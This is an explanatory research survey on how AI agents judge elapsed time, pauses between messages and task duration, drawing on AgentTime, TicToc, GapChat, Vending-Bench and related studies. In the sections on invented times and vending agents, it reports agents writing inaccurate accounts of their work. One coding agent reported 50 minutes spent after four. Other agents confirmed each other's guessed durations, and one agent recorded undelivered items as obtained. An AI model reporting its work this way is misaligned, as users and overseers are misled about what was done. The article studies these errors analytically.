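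The cues included the printed running times and dated log entries described earlier. An agent that lists its files early in a run and again at the end may also get two clock readings to compare. Agents also make predictions to themselves, such as "this should take about ten minutes", which anyone reading the transcript later, including the same model, could mistake for a record of the time taken.

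Most of the error in the scrubbed condition came from the science questions, at least for Sol and Astra. The researchers give the scrubbed figures with and without these questions, and the last column of this table is calculated from those two figures. Fable's and Astra's figures in the first column are also calculated, from the reported increases.

| Agent | With time cues | Scrubbed, all tasks | Scrubbed, without the questions | Scrubbed, questions only |
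|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | about 1.4 | about 2.6 | 2.0 | about 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.07 | 5.38 | 1.7 | about 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 1.0 | about 2.6 | 1.4 | about 6 |

On the 13 longer tasks, all three agents were within a factor of about two on average, even without the cues, while on the questions Sol was out by a factor of about 24. Part of this difference arises because the same error in seconds produces a larger deviation factor on a shorter run. An estimate of one minute for a 20-second run has a deviation factor of 3, whereas the same 40-second error would hardly show in a half-hour run.

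The design of the scrubbed condition probably matters more. An agent that answers a science question from memory spends nearly all its time reasoning and then writes a short answer. The researchers removed the encrypted reasoning along with the time cues, presumably because they couldn't search it for times. That left a question and a brief answer, much the same whether the model had reasoned for ten seconds or ten minutes. The model had lost both the clock readings and most of the text whose length could have hinted at the duration, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

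The agents also differed in how readily they gave a number. Astra gave none at first in 29 of its 46 scrubbed answers, and the researchers had to ask again for a best estimate. Fable gave none at first in eight. Sol always gave a number straight away, and its estimates were the worst of the three.

### Transcript length

An average error of 1.4 to 2 times on the longer tasks is far better than GPT-5's results on the six jobs, but the scrubbed figures alone can't show that these agents have some sense of time. If all 13 tasks took between 5 and 20 minutes, for example, an agent that always answered "ten minutes" would never be off by more than a factor of two. The researchers don't compare the estimates with such a constant guess.

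A scrubbed transcript also contains plenty of evidence of how long a task took, because it records what the agent did. Training a small model, for example, takes longer than listing a folder. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that agents may have learned typical durations from training data in which tool calls carry timestamps, or may rely on assumptions about how fast they write. They say their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

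The length of the transcript is an even simpler clue. In a preliminary study of 200 runs in each harness, mostly with earlier models, the researchers compared each run's running time with the number of visible events in its transcript and with the agent's own report of how long it had worked.

| Correlation with actual running time | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Number of visible events | 0.91 | 0.52 |
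| Agent's own report | 0.86 | 0.48 |

In both harnesses, counting events predicted which runs had been long slightly better than asking the agent did. This fits an earlier post about the same project, which reported that agents in one set of runs spent more than 80% of the time thinking and generating text, and little of it waiting for tools. When an agent is nearly always writing, a longer transcript usually means a longer run. It is unclear why the count worked so much less well in Codex, though one event there may cover anything from a moment's work to several minutes of hidden reasoning.

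A model can benefit from this without an exact count, which it probably doesn't have. *Context Language Models* (2026) gave models 50 prompts of varying length and asked how many tokens each contained. On the longer prompts, the models tended to repeat a few values, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400 tokens. They did better when the prompt included hints about the count so far, especially when a hint appeared near the question. A model may therefore recognise that a transcript is long without being able to estimate its length reliably.

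The earlier post also tested whether the agents' reports reflected anything besides transcript length. After controlling for length, the reports still had a correlation of 0.4 with the actual running time, so among runs with transcripts of about the same length, agents tended to give higher estimates for those that had taken longer. The post concluded that agents don't just track the number of tokens.

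That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the agents have a sense of time. They made these reports in their own sessions, where the printed running times and log entries were still available. An agent that read a few of those would estimate time better than a bare count of events would, and a correlation of 0.4 is about what one might expect if agents consulted them only some of the time. The correlation is also modest, accounting for only about 16% of the variation that transcript length leaves unexplained. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko left this figure out of the full paper and wrote that the correlations do not establish whether the reports add information beyond transcript length.

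A more informative test would remove the time cues and also control for length, but nobody seems to have published one. Because the model has only its context to go on, a positive result would show only that it can infer duration from the rest of the text, such as the difficulty of the steps. That inference can still be useful, and people make it too when they judge how long a colleague must have spent on a report.

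### Invented and borrowed times

Agents don't always check the clock readings available to them. In PHP Boy Scout's *Why can't agents tell the time?* (2026), a programmer describes a coding agent that set itself 90 minutes to explore a technical question. About four minutes later, it said it had used around 50 minutes, and it included that figure in its written report. In another session, with a two-hour limit, the agent began by writing down "started 08:43 UTC". It finished at about 09:10 and gave the time correctly.

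According to the programmer, an agent makes a plan, estimates how long each step will take, and adds up those estimates when someone asks how long the work took. Two working programs and several rounds of tests might well take an engineer 50 minutes. He based this explanation on a few sessions and did not test it, but it fits Garikaparthi's results for GPT-5. The remarks about expected durations that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found in transcripts could plausibly contribute to the error, since an agent that has its own forecast in the context but no clock reading may report the forecast as the elapsed time.

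Something similar can happen between agents in AI Village, a project in which several companies' models have worked together on computer tasks since April 2025. The earlier post on the AgentTime work reports from the project's logs that the agents tracked their working time very accurately when timestamps were present. Across 6,070 pauses during which agents had chosen to stay idle, the typical gap between estimated and actual time more than doubled. We would expect this if the agents were relying on text to estimate time, because an idle agent adds nothing to the transcript, whether it waits two minutes or twenty.

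The agents also seemed to copy one another. After an agent had read another's estimate, its own next estimate was within 2 minutes of that number, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases where it had not. Once, an agent claimed to have worked for "80+ minutes" after working for 74. A second agent confirmed the claim within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it.

It can be reasonable for an agent without a clock to copy another agent's estimate, since the other agent may have had access to one, and in this case the copied number was close. But when three agents give the same duration because they copied a single guess, their agreement can be mistaken for three separate measurements. The post covers AI Village in only two short paragraphs and doesn't explain how it matched the cases, and the later paper doesn't mention the project, so these numbers are best treated as preliminary.

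A written guess can also outlast the session that produced it. The coding agent's estimate that it had used about 50 minutes was still in its report on the project's wiki when the programmer wrote about it. To another agent reading the page, the estimate would look like an ordinary record of time spent.

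## Pauses between messages

A pause between messages is the hardest interval for a model to estimate because it leaves no text. A long reply at least leaves many tokens, and a log often records how long a slow tool ran.

The possible error is also much larger for pauses than for replies. A model that misjudges how long a single reply took is usually off by seconds or minutes, but a user may answer after three seconds or three months, and the text can be identical in both cases.

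This causes the temporal blindness that Cheng and colleagues describe, which leads an agent to make two opposite errors when deciding whether to look something up again.

### Stale answers and needless look-ups

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a company's share price at 9:30 a.m., and the assistant calls a tool that returns $84.20. At 3 p.m. the user asks, "What would 50 shares cost me?" If the assistant multiplies the price in its context by 50, it will answer $4,210. The multiplication is correct, but the price is five and a half hours old, and the user may place an order based on it.

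Suppose a user asks for the radius of the Earth, and the assistant looks it up and finds 6,371 kilometres. Three months later the user returns to the conversation and asks for the circumference. The assistant looks up the radius again before multiplying it by 2π. The answer, about 40,030 kilometres, is right, but the user had to wait for an unnecessary look-up, since the Earth's radius does not change meaningfully in three months.

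Cheng and colleagues recommend that an agent answer two questions, "Do I know this?" and "Is this information still valid?", according to a summary of the research by one of its co-authors. In both examples the answer to the first is yes. The answer to the second depends on how long the pause was and how quickly the information goes out of date, so an agent that considers only one of these factors will often get the answer wrong.

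### How TicToc works

Cheng and colleagues built TicToc, a benchmark to test whether agents make this decision as people would. Its 76 scenarios, each with its own tools, fall into three classes of time sensitivity.

| Time sensitivity | Scenarios | Conversations | Typical pauses | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 544 | 3 minutes, 3 days, 3 months | Airline baggage rules, facts about planets |
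| Medium | 25 | 681 | 3 minutes, 3 hours, 3 days | Hotel rooms, laundry orders |
| High | 22 | 639 | 3 seconds, 3 minutes, 3 hours | Share trading, a patient's vital signs |

The researchers wrote example conversations by hand and had GPT-4o generate more like them. GPT-4.1 and then human reviewers removed the faulty ones, leaving 1,864. In each conversation the assistant uses a tool, and the user later asks for something that may or may not require using it again. The last message could not contain a hint such as "try again now", so only the pause showed how old the earlier result was.

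Each conversation had three versions, with a short, a medium and a long pause before the last message. Students and paid online workers then judged whether the assistant should call a tool or answer directly. They could choose either option firmly or say they were unsure but leaned one way. The researchers scored the four choices from 0 (firmly for answering directly) to 3 (firmly for a tool call) and averaged the scores of at least five people. They discarded surveys in which someone repeatedly wanted fresh information after a short pause but not after a longer one.

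The three pauses gave 5,592 versions in all. For the test, the researchers kept the 3,016 in which people preferred either a tool call or a direct answer. The others were presumably too close to a tie.

To score a model, the researchers use a normalized alignment rate, which gives the two kinds of case equal weight:

normalized alignment rate = ½ × (share of tool calls where people wanted one + share of direct answers where people wanted one)

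A model that always calls the tool matches people's choices in all of the first group and none of the second, so it scores 50%. A model that never calls the tool also scores 50%, and one that chooses at random scores 50% on average. Without the normalization, a model could score well by always making the more common choice in the data.

### What the timestamps changed

Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models, including several from OpenAI and open models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, and most scored close to chance.

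Those low scores are weak evidence about the models' judgment, because the three versions of a conversation are identical without the timestamps. Knowing that share prices change quickly doesn't help a model much either, because the researchers gave the fast-changing scenarios shorter pauses. Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B still called a tool nearly every time, while the OpenAI and Qwen models usually answered directly.

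The OpenAI models and some of the larger Qwen models improved noticeably when every message had a timestamp, but no model scored above 65%. Performance was poor in all three classes, though slightly better in the medium one.

With timestamps, most models made more tool calls, both in cases where people wanted fresh information and in cases where they didn't. Calls should have fallen in the second group. A model that went from calling a tool in 30% of the first group and 20% of the second to 50% and 40% would still score 55%, because it would be right more often in the first group and wrong more often in the second. For many models, the timestamps seem to have worked partly as a general prompt to check things.

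In another version of the test, the researchers stated the length of the pause, with a note such as "2 minutes passed", so the models didn't have to calculate it. Most models did no better than with timestamps alone, and the few that improved gained at most about four percentage points.

Knowing how long a pause lasted and judging what it implies are therefore separate steps. In the share price example, the first step gives five and a half hours. In the second, the model has to recognise that share prices move within minutes, conclude that $84.20 is too old to use, and call the tool. On other benchmarks described earlier, most current models can subtract one time from another when asked. Doing the subtraction for the models in TicToc barely helped, so most of their failures there come after that step.

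### Reasoning and conversation length

Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with and without long written reasoning, and found that the reasoning did little or nothing to help the models take the second step.

The models seldom reasoned about time. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and only 9% to 16% contained any word about time, such as "date" or "hour". Written reasoning may leave out things that influence a model's answer, but these models mostly seem to have overlooked the pause rather than misjudged its length.

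The smaller models also sometimes failed to follow their own reasoning. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen3-1.7B wrote in its reasoning that it could answer directly, then called a tool anyway. These cases accounted for 61% of its needless calls. Models with at least 8 billion parameters did this less than 2% of the time.

Conversation length had a clearer effect than reasoning. In conversations of 13 or more turns, the models called tools more often and agreed less with people than in shorter ones, with or without timestamps. Longer conversations might also have had longer pauses, so the researchers repeated the comparison with pauses of about three minutes and again with pauses of about three days. Calls increased with length both times.

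Cheng and colleagues suggest that models may use the number of turns to estimate roughly how stale earlier information is. If so, they are again inferring time from text, and the number of turns is a poor measure of it because 20 quick messages can take less time than a lunch break. Other explanations are possible. For example, a long conversation may already contain more tool calls, and a model may simply continue the pattern.

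### Prompting and further training

A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. The researchers then wrote a longer prompt with two worked examples. In one, an assistant that found a houseplant's soil wet five minutes ago has no reason to measure it again, but should do so after four days. In the other, a student's exam result was still pending a few seconds ago, so it is too soon to check again, but checking is worthwhile after a week.

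The longer prompt helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini substantially. They probably already had the information that soil dries out and that professors eventually finish marking, but lacked a cue to apply it to the pause. Most of the other models improved little or not at all.

Further training worked better. The researchers took five open models with at most 8 billion parameters and used direct preference optimization, a method that gives a model a preferred and a rejected response to the same input and adjusts it to make the preferred one relatively more likely. They also required a wider gap between the two where people had been more certain, by setting a margin:

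margin = |average human score − 1.5|

A score of 1.5 is a tie. If everyone firmly wants a tool call, the average is 3 and the margin is 1.5, the largest possible. An average of 1.6 gives a margin of only 0.1, so training concentrates on the clear cases.

All five models trained on 50 scenarios and made very large gains on the other 26, so memorising the answers for particular scenarios cannot explain the improvement. But GPT-4o generated the conversations in both sets, and the human judgments came from the same survey, so the gains may be smaller in real conversations. The researchers did not try the method on larger models.

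TicToc appeared in the findings volume of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, but many of the models it tested, including o3, date from 2025 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published results for the newest models, which may well do better, particularly with worked examples in the prompt.

### Is human preference the right standard?

The benchmark counts a model as wrong when it calls a tool and people would have preferred a direct answer. But looking something up is often very cheap. A simple rule is to call the tool when

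chance that the information is out of date × cost of a wrong answer > cost of the call

Suppose a look-up costs one cent, including the user's wait, and a wrong answer costs the user two dollars. The assistant should then look again whenever the chance that the answer has changed is above 0.5%. Someone who saw a shop's stock level ten minutes ago might reasonably assume it still holds, but an assistant that checks again might be just as reasonable. TicToc would count that check as an error and give it the same weight as relying on an old reading of a patient's vital signs.

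Extra calls are not always harmless, because some of TicToc's tools make bookings or dispatch vehicles. In one type of conversation, the user repeats a request that has already succeeded, as if they had forgotten. An assistant that calls the tool again could book a second hotel room.

The ease of look-ups doesn't explain most of the poor results either. A model that followed the rule above would call tools more often than people wanted but would seldom miss a call that mattered. Before they had timestamps, the OpenAI and Qwen models made the more serious mistake of calling too rarely. Nearly all the models also failed to separate the two kinds of case, which would be a problem under any plausible weighting of missed and unnecessary calls.

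The comparison with people was also somewhat uneven. People taking the survey saw the time elapsed and were told to consider how quickly the information changes, with share prices and the list of United Nations members as examples, but the models got no comparable guidance in the main test. When the longer prompt included such guidance, o3 and o4-mini came much closer to people's judgments, so the instructions may explain part of their original shortfall. Other models got the same guidance and hardly improved, so the instructions can't explain their results.

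### Catching up after a gap

The distinction between knowing how long a gap lasted and drawing conclusions from it had already appeared in research on small talk. In *Mind the Gap Between Conversations for Improved Long-Term Dialogue Generation*, Zhang, Naradowsky and Miyao (2023) wanted chatbots to resume a conversation the way a friend would. In their example, one speaker mentions a doctoral thesis and a book reading that is about to start. Two hours later, a friend would ask about the reading, while a chatbot that ignores the gap asks about progress on the thesis.

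The GapChat dataset contains 650 conversations split into 2,650 sessions. Pairs of online workers talked about invented lives in which events such as a cookery course or a house move took a stated length of time. Between sessions, the researchers moved these lives forward by ten minutes to a year and told each worker how far their events had progressed.

To make a model respond to the gap, the researchers had ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) identify the events under way and estimate how long each would normally take. Ordinary software then compared these durations with the gap and labelled each event, from "no significant progress" to "finished". For example, if getting a driving licence takes two months and the gap is six weeks, the label is "3/4 finished". The researchers also tried schedules listing the steps a speaker would have completed and those still to come.

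Human raters compared the resulting conversations with those of a smaller model trained on GapChat but given no information about time. The table shows ChatGPT's ratings for time-awareness, where zero means no better than the smaller model.

| Information given to ChatGPT | Rating |
|---|---|
| No information about time | 20.3 |
| Length of the gap | 16.7 |
| Progress labels | 38.8 |
| Schedules | 47.8 |
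| Progress labels and schedules | 52.6 |

Giving ChatGPT the length of the gap didn't improve its rating, although its greetings and goodbyes got better. The rating rose when ChatGPT also received the consequences of the gap, which other parts of the system had worked out. Zhang and colleagues got a similar rating, 50.6, from a version of the smaller model trained with both kinds of information.

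The extra information also helped the smaller model choose what to talk about. In 46 of 60 pairs of consecutive sessions, the version with progress labels avoided asking about events that could not have progressed. The version without the extra information did so in only 17.

ChatGPT has changed a great deal since 2023, so the ratings are out of date, but Cheng and colleagues later found a similar pattern in tool use. Research has since moved from small talk to situations where misjudging a gap can do harm. Su and colleagues studied returning users with medical appointments and visa interviews, and *Before You Continue* examines questions about fasting before sedation.

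### Bedtime in the morning

The best-known case from a deployed assistant is Claude's habit of telling users to go to bed, sometimes in the morning. Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called it "a bit of a character tic" in May 2026 and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. According to IBM's *Why is Claude telling you to go to sleep?* (2026), he also said that Claude sometimes tells him to sleep during the day, but that the advice is very useful when it is right.

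Outside experts have offered several explanations for why Claude tells users to go to sleep. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the Stanford bioengineer Jan Liphardt, who thinks Claude is repeating what it has read about people needing sleep at night. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI laboratory, suggests that hidden instructions may contribute, or that Claude starts to end a conversation when its context is nearly full. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers it unlikely that Anthropic is trying to save computing power, since the company had recently secured a large amount.

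None of these explanations requires a pause, but a pause could easily produce the same mistake. If a user stops work at 11 p.m. and continues the same conversation at 8:30 the next morning, the new message appears directly after the late-night ones. Without a timestamp, "get some rest" would be a natural reply. The published accounts don't say whether the users had been away, so this is a guess.

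The software around a model can also mishandle a pause. Anthropic describes a change to its harness that was meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, the harness cleared reasoning again on every later turn, keeping only the latest block.

### Orders that had not arrived

An agent that runs a business has to wait for suppliers as well as users. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation from Andon Labs, an agent manages a vending machine over a long period. Each task is simple, but the agent's performance often declines as the simulation goes on.

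According to The Decoder, a typical breakdown begins when the agent misreads its situation, for instance by treating an order as delivered when it hasn't arrived. The agent then repeats itself or gives up. Every model tested had runs that went wrong through misread delivery schedules, forgotten orders or long digressions. These failures occurred regardless of how much text the model could hold in its context, so running out of context doesn't seem to be the main cause.

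This resembles the mistake with the share price, except that the agent assumes too much change instead of too little. An expected delivery date is a forecast, so once it has passed, the agent still has to check whether the goods came. Checking matters more in the successor benchmark. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year in which deliveries can be late or fail altogether. But the score is the money left at the end, which also depends on prices, suppliers and refunds, so it can't show how much an agent lost by misjudging a wait.

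Fortune (2026) reports that a real vending agent, called Vendo, made a similar mistake before a conference. It lost track of several orders and noted that it had obtained items when it hadn't. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. Vendo was handling dozens of requests at once, so the cause was probably poor record-keeping rather than a misjudged delay. But an agent that returns to such a note days later may have no other record of the order and no reason to check whether the goods came.

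## Predicting how long a task will take

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent how long it would need to add a search page to a website. The agent estimates two or three days, which might have been reasonable for a person. The programmer tells it to go ahead, and it finishes in twelve minutes.

The leading explanation for errors like this is that the agent based its estimate of its own time on how long people take. Training text contains many project plans, invoices and blog posts that record how long people spent on a job, but far less about how long any particular model takes. Garikaparthi argues that models can roughly estimate how long tasks take people, but that nothing in their training data connects a task's difficulty with their own processing time.

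If this account is right, forecasts should be too high wherever a model works faster than people do. They should increase with how hard a task looks to a person, and they should stay the same when the model runs on faster hardware. The strictest form of the account also implies that a model will give the same forecast for itself as for a human professional.

### Forecasts for short tasks

Before each of 68 tasks, Garikaparthi asked the model how many seconds the task would take, then timed it. The ratios in this table are predicted time divided by actual time, so a ratio of 1 means the prediction was exact.

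| Model | Median ratio | Mean ratio | Correlation with actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 7.03 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 4.41 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 2.66 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | 1.48 | −0.06 |

The paper's headline result, that forecasts are four to seven times too high, describes only the two OpenAI models. The typical forecast from each small open model was too low. Their mean ratios are above 1 only because a few forecasts were far too high. (An appendix gives slightly different correlations for these two models, also close to zero.)

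Part of the gap between the two pairs of models probably comes from speed. The open models ran more slowly, so a 30-second guess that was much too high for GPT-4o could be about right for OLMo3-7B. But the human-duration account doesn't explain why the open models' forecasts were almost unrelated to the actual times. Someone guessing from human experience would expect writing a pattern-matching engine to take much longer than writing "hello world". OLMo3-7B's forecasts were 1.15 times the actual time on trivial tasks and 0.39 times on the hardest ones, so they rose much too slowly with difficulty, if at all.

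GPT-5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.55 with actual running times, which accounts for about 30% of the variation in those times. The correlation rises to 0.65 when both quantities are on a logarithmic scale. Garikaparthi suggests that larger models have learned which kinds of task usually call for long responses. That would help them forecast running times without giving them a sense of time. GPT-5's forecasts were wrong mainly in their scale, and less in how they ranked tasks from shortest to longest.

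Varying GPT-5's reasoning effort gave some support to the idea that forecasts don't account for the model's own speed. Its median forecast was 7.78 times too high at the lowest setting and 3.78 times too high at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes the difference to the extra reasoning, which makes the work take longer and brings the actual time closer to a human-scale guess.

He says the same of Qwen3-8B, whose median ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.59 when it reasoned at length before answering. That doesn't quite fit the numbers, because the extra reasoning made responses at least three times as long. If the forecasts hadn't changed, the ratio would have fallen to about 0.26 or lower. The forecasts must have risen too, though not enough to keep the ratio from falling.

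The evidence is clearer from the six larger jobs, in which GPT-5 and GPT-4o worked as agents with tools. The approximate forecasts below are again calculated from the paper's ratios.

| Job | GPT-5's forecast | GPT-4o's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Build a landing page | 6 min | 1.5 min |
| Debug a project with several files | 7 min | 3 min |
| Run a data analysis | 4 min | 4 min |
| Build a command-line tool | 10 min | 8 min |
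| Restructure old code | 8 min | 5 min |
| Write a set of tests | 25 min | 20 min |

GPT-5 finished every job in about a minute, while GPT-4o took ten minutes on each of the last four. But the two models gave similar forecasts for those four jobs and ranked them in nearly the same order. We would expect this if each model were judging the job rather than its own speed. GPT-4o's forecasts for those four runs were fairly close to the actual time, between 0.4 and 2 times as long, but only because something had delayed the runs.

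### Which task will take longer?

A model that can't estimate its own speed might still predict which of two tasks will take it longer. Garikaparthi's models were nearly always right on randomly chosen pairs. He considered this test too easy, because many of the pairs differed by a factor of two to four and a rule such as "code takes longer than summaries" often gave the answer. He therefore built the 26 difficult pairs mentioned earlier.

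Eleven of the pairs were counter-intuitive: the task with the harder label finished first. For example, a beginner's programming exercise labelled "easy" took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables, labelled "trivial", took 20.3 seconds. Five pairs had nearly identical times, and ten combined different kinds of task with similar times. The table shows how many pairs each model got right. The figures for different kinds of task are the total minus the other two groups.

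| Model | Counter-intuitive (11) | Near-identical (5) | Different kinds (10) | All (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| OLMo3-7B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 3 | 6 | 14 |

Garikaparthi most stresses GPT-5's score of 2 out of 11. He takes it as evidence that the model judges how long a task will take by how hard it looks, which misleads it on exactly these pairs.

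That may be true, but 11 pairs are very few. Random guessing would get two or fewer right about 3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four random guessers would do so badly is about 12%. The other three models got close to half right. In three of the 11 pairs the two times differ by 4% or less, and in one of these the listed times point to the other task. Garikaparthi decided that pair by majority vote over six runs.

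The random pairs matter more in practice because a scheduler deciding which of two jobs to start first will usually face pairs like those. A model that judges them by apparent difficulty will usually be right. Garikaparthi chose the difficult pairs because they show where this rule fails, so we can't use them to estimate how often it fails in ordinary use.

### Forecasts for longer work

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three agents in AgentTime how many minutes each of the 222 tasks would take. In a separate session, each agent then did the task with no requested duration or time limit.

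| Agent | Forecasts too high | Median forecast | Median running time | Average ratio of forecast to actual time | Deviation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | about 3 | 3.8 |

Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average ratio but not in the deviation factor. Most of Sol's error is a consistent overestimate, so dividing all its forecasts by three would help a lot. Fable's average ratio is only 1.3, so dividing its forecasts by a constant would remove little of its error.

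All three agents gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, although Sol typically finished in less than half the time Fable needed. As with GPT-5 and GPT-4o, the forecasts seem to depend on the task much more than on the agent doing it. (Fifteen minutes is also a very common round number, which may have helped the medians to coincide.)

But people would generally need much longer than 15 minutes for the tasks in this collection, which include rebuilding whole programs and replicating research papers. Those could take a person days. If the agents started from the time a person would need, they had already reduced it considerably.

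### The compression exponent

An average ratio doesn't show whether an agent can tell a short task from a long one. For that, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the forecasts and the running times:

log(forecast) = α + β × log(running time)

The slope β is the compression exponent. Suppose three tasks take 2, 10 and 50 minutes, each five times as long as the one before, and three forecasters make these predictions:

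| Actual time | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 6 min | 90 min | 10 min |
| 10 min | 30 min | 90 min | 22 min |
| 50 min | 150 min | 90 min | 50 min |
| Compression exponent | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Forecaster A's predictions are always three times too high, but they grow in proportion to the actual times, so the exponent is 1. Forecaster B gives the same answer every time, so the exponent is 0. Forecaster C's predictions grow by a factor of about 2.24, the square root of 5, whenever the actual time grows by a factor of 5, so the exponent is 0.5. C is exactly right about the longest task and five times too high about the shortest, as typically happens when a forecaster moves every guess towards the same value.

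The exponent was 0.89 for Fable and Sol and 1.12 for Astra. When one task took ten times as long as another, the forecast was typically about 8 times as long for Fable and Sol and 13 times as long for Astra. Given the uncertainty in the estimates, all three agents' forecasts are close to proportional to the actual durations. The forecasts distinguish long tasks from short ones fairly well, even though they often miss the actual duration by a factor of about three.

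### An hour and a half for everything

An earlier experiment by the same researchers gave almost the opposite result. It used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent receives a finished program and its documentation and must write its own version from scratch, without internet access. Before starting, the agent had to put its forecast on the first line of its output.

| | Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
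|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 99 min | 72 min |
| Mean running time | 85 min | 17.5 min |
| Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | 64% | 1% |
| Compression exponent | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Both agents guessed around an hour and a half for most tasks, regardless of how long the tasks took. When a run took ten times as long, the forecast was only 1.5 to 1.7 times as long. Opus 4.8 looks much better calibrated than GPT-5.5 because its runs happened to average about as long as its usual guess. On runs under 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's.

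Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from how varied their tasks are. AgentTime's tasks range from answering a single science question to training a model, so a forecaster could get a respectable slope by knowing only the kind of task. ProgramBench's tasks all involve the same kind of work, so the agent has to judge how much longer one program will take to rebuild than another. Garikaparthi's models had a similar difficulty when he replaced random pairs with closely matched ones.

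Random variation between runs also matters more when the tasks are alike. An agent may take 12 minutes on one attempt at a task and 25 on the next, and no one could predict the difference. This variation flattens the fitted line, especially when the running times cover a narrow range, as with GPT-5.5, whose runs all took between 5 and 38 minutes.

The studies also used different models and asked for the forecast at different points. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that writing down a forecast might change how long an agent then works. They later repeated the ProgramBench test with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, this time asking for the forecast in a separate session. The forecasts still tended to be too high, but because the models had changed too, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the timing. A slope calculated within each of AgentTime's 18 benchmarks would help to separate these explanations,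 but the paper reports only the overall slope.

The later ProgramBench test also varied how much the agent could learn before forecasting. Some sessions gave it only the task, some added the program's documentation, and some let it try things out in a working environment. These additions didn't consistently improve the forecasts, and Sol's forecasts became longer with each one.

One reason may be that Sol tended to stop after about half an hour almost regardless of the program. The documentation shows how much work a thorough job would take, but Sol's running time depended heavily on when it decided it had done enough. People have the same problem when they estimate how long they will spend tidying a house.

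### Asking about a person instead

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested the human-duration account more directly by changing one phrase in the question. In 4,100 fresh sessions without tools, they asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional".

Fable's forecasts were about four times longer for the human than for itself, and Sol's about three times longer. The wording of the rest of the question made little difference. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the answers by around 10%, and replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" by about 3%.

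The strictest form of the account, that models simply report how long a person would take, is therefore wrong, at least for these two models. In one extreme case, rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua, Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a human, about two years of full-time work. Sol estimated 240 minutes for itself and 250,000 for a human.

The evidence better fits a weaker version of the account, in which a model may start with the time a person would need and not reduce it enough. For example, if a job takes a person 90 minutes and an agent 10, an agent that divides the human time by three will forecast 30 minutes, which is three times the actual time. Sol's average error in the main study was about that large, though the two experiments used different samples of tasks.

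The size of the reduction also depended on the task. On short tasks, neither model predicted it would be faster than a person, but on the longest ones both predicted they would be about ten times as fast. The account therefore works best for short tasks, and nearly all of Garikaparthi's tasks were short. The main exception was OSWorld, a test of using ordinary desktop software, on which both models predicted the human would be faster.

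The source of the reduction is less clear. The models' time estimates for themselves were only slightly shorter than those for "a frontier AI agent", so they may be based mostly on training text about AI agents in general. Recent training text includes many descriptions of agents finishing long jobs quickly. When the researchers asked for reasons, the models sometimes justified an estimate for a human by naming the person who had first written the program. For their own estimates, they listed the technical steps and never mentioned being an AI.

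The experiment compares forecasts only with one another. It can't show whether the human figures were accurate, because the researchers didn't time any people.

### Forecasting tokens

Agents make the opposite error when they forecast resources instead of time. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents know how much more of a resource they will use to finish a task they have already started. It tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in four environments. Three of these (a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require searching for information, and repairs to real software) measured resource use in tokens. The fourth simulated a warehouse business with limits on money, storage space and weeks.

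The researchers recorded a complete run without a budget. They then replayed it up to each step, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked for a range for how much more it would need. The model could also say that it could no longer finish the task within the budget. The researchers could check every answer against the rest of the recorded run.

The most accurate predicted ranges were Gemini's in the warehouse, which contained the right answer 50.2% of the time, and the other results were mostly well below that. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, ranges that missed were more often too low than too high. Models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

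In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues also asked for a single figure at the start of the task, and those forecasts were usually too low as well. This makes the results harder to reconcile with the overestimates, because a model's belief that it is nearly done would not explain low forecasts made before the work begins.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in programming agents. The agents could inspect the code before estimating how many tokens they would use to repair it. Every model tended to underestimate, and the correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39.

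The two kinds of error can easily occur together, because converting tokens into time requires an estimate of speed. Suppose a model predicts that it will write 10,000 tokens at 10 a second, which would take 1,000 seconds. If it instead writes 20,000 tokens at 80 a second, it will finish in 250 seconds. Its token forecast would be half the actual count, and its time forecast would be four times the actual time.

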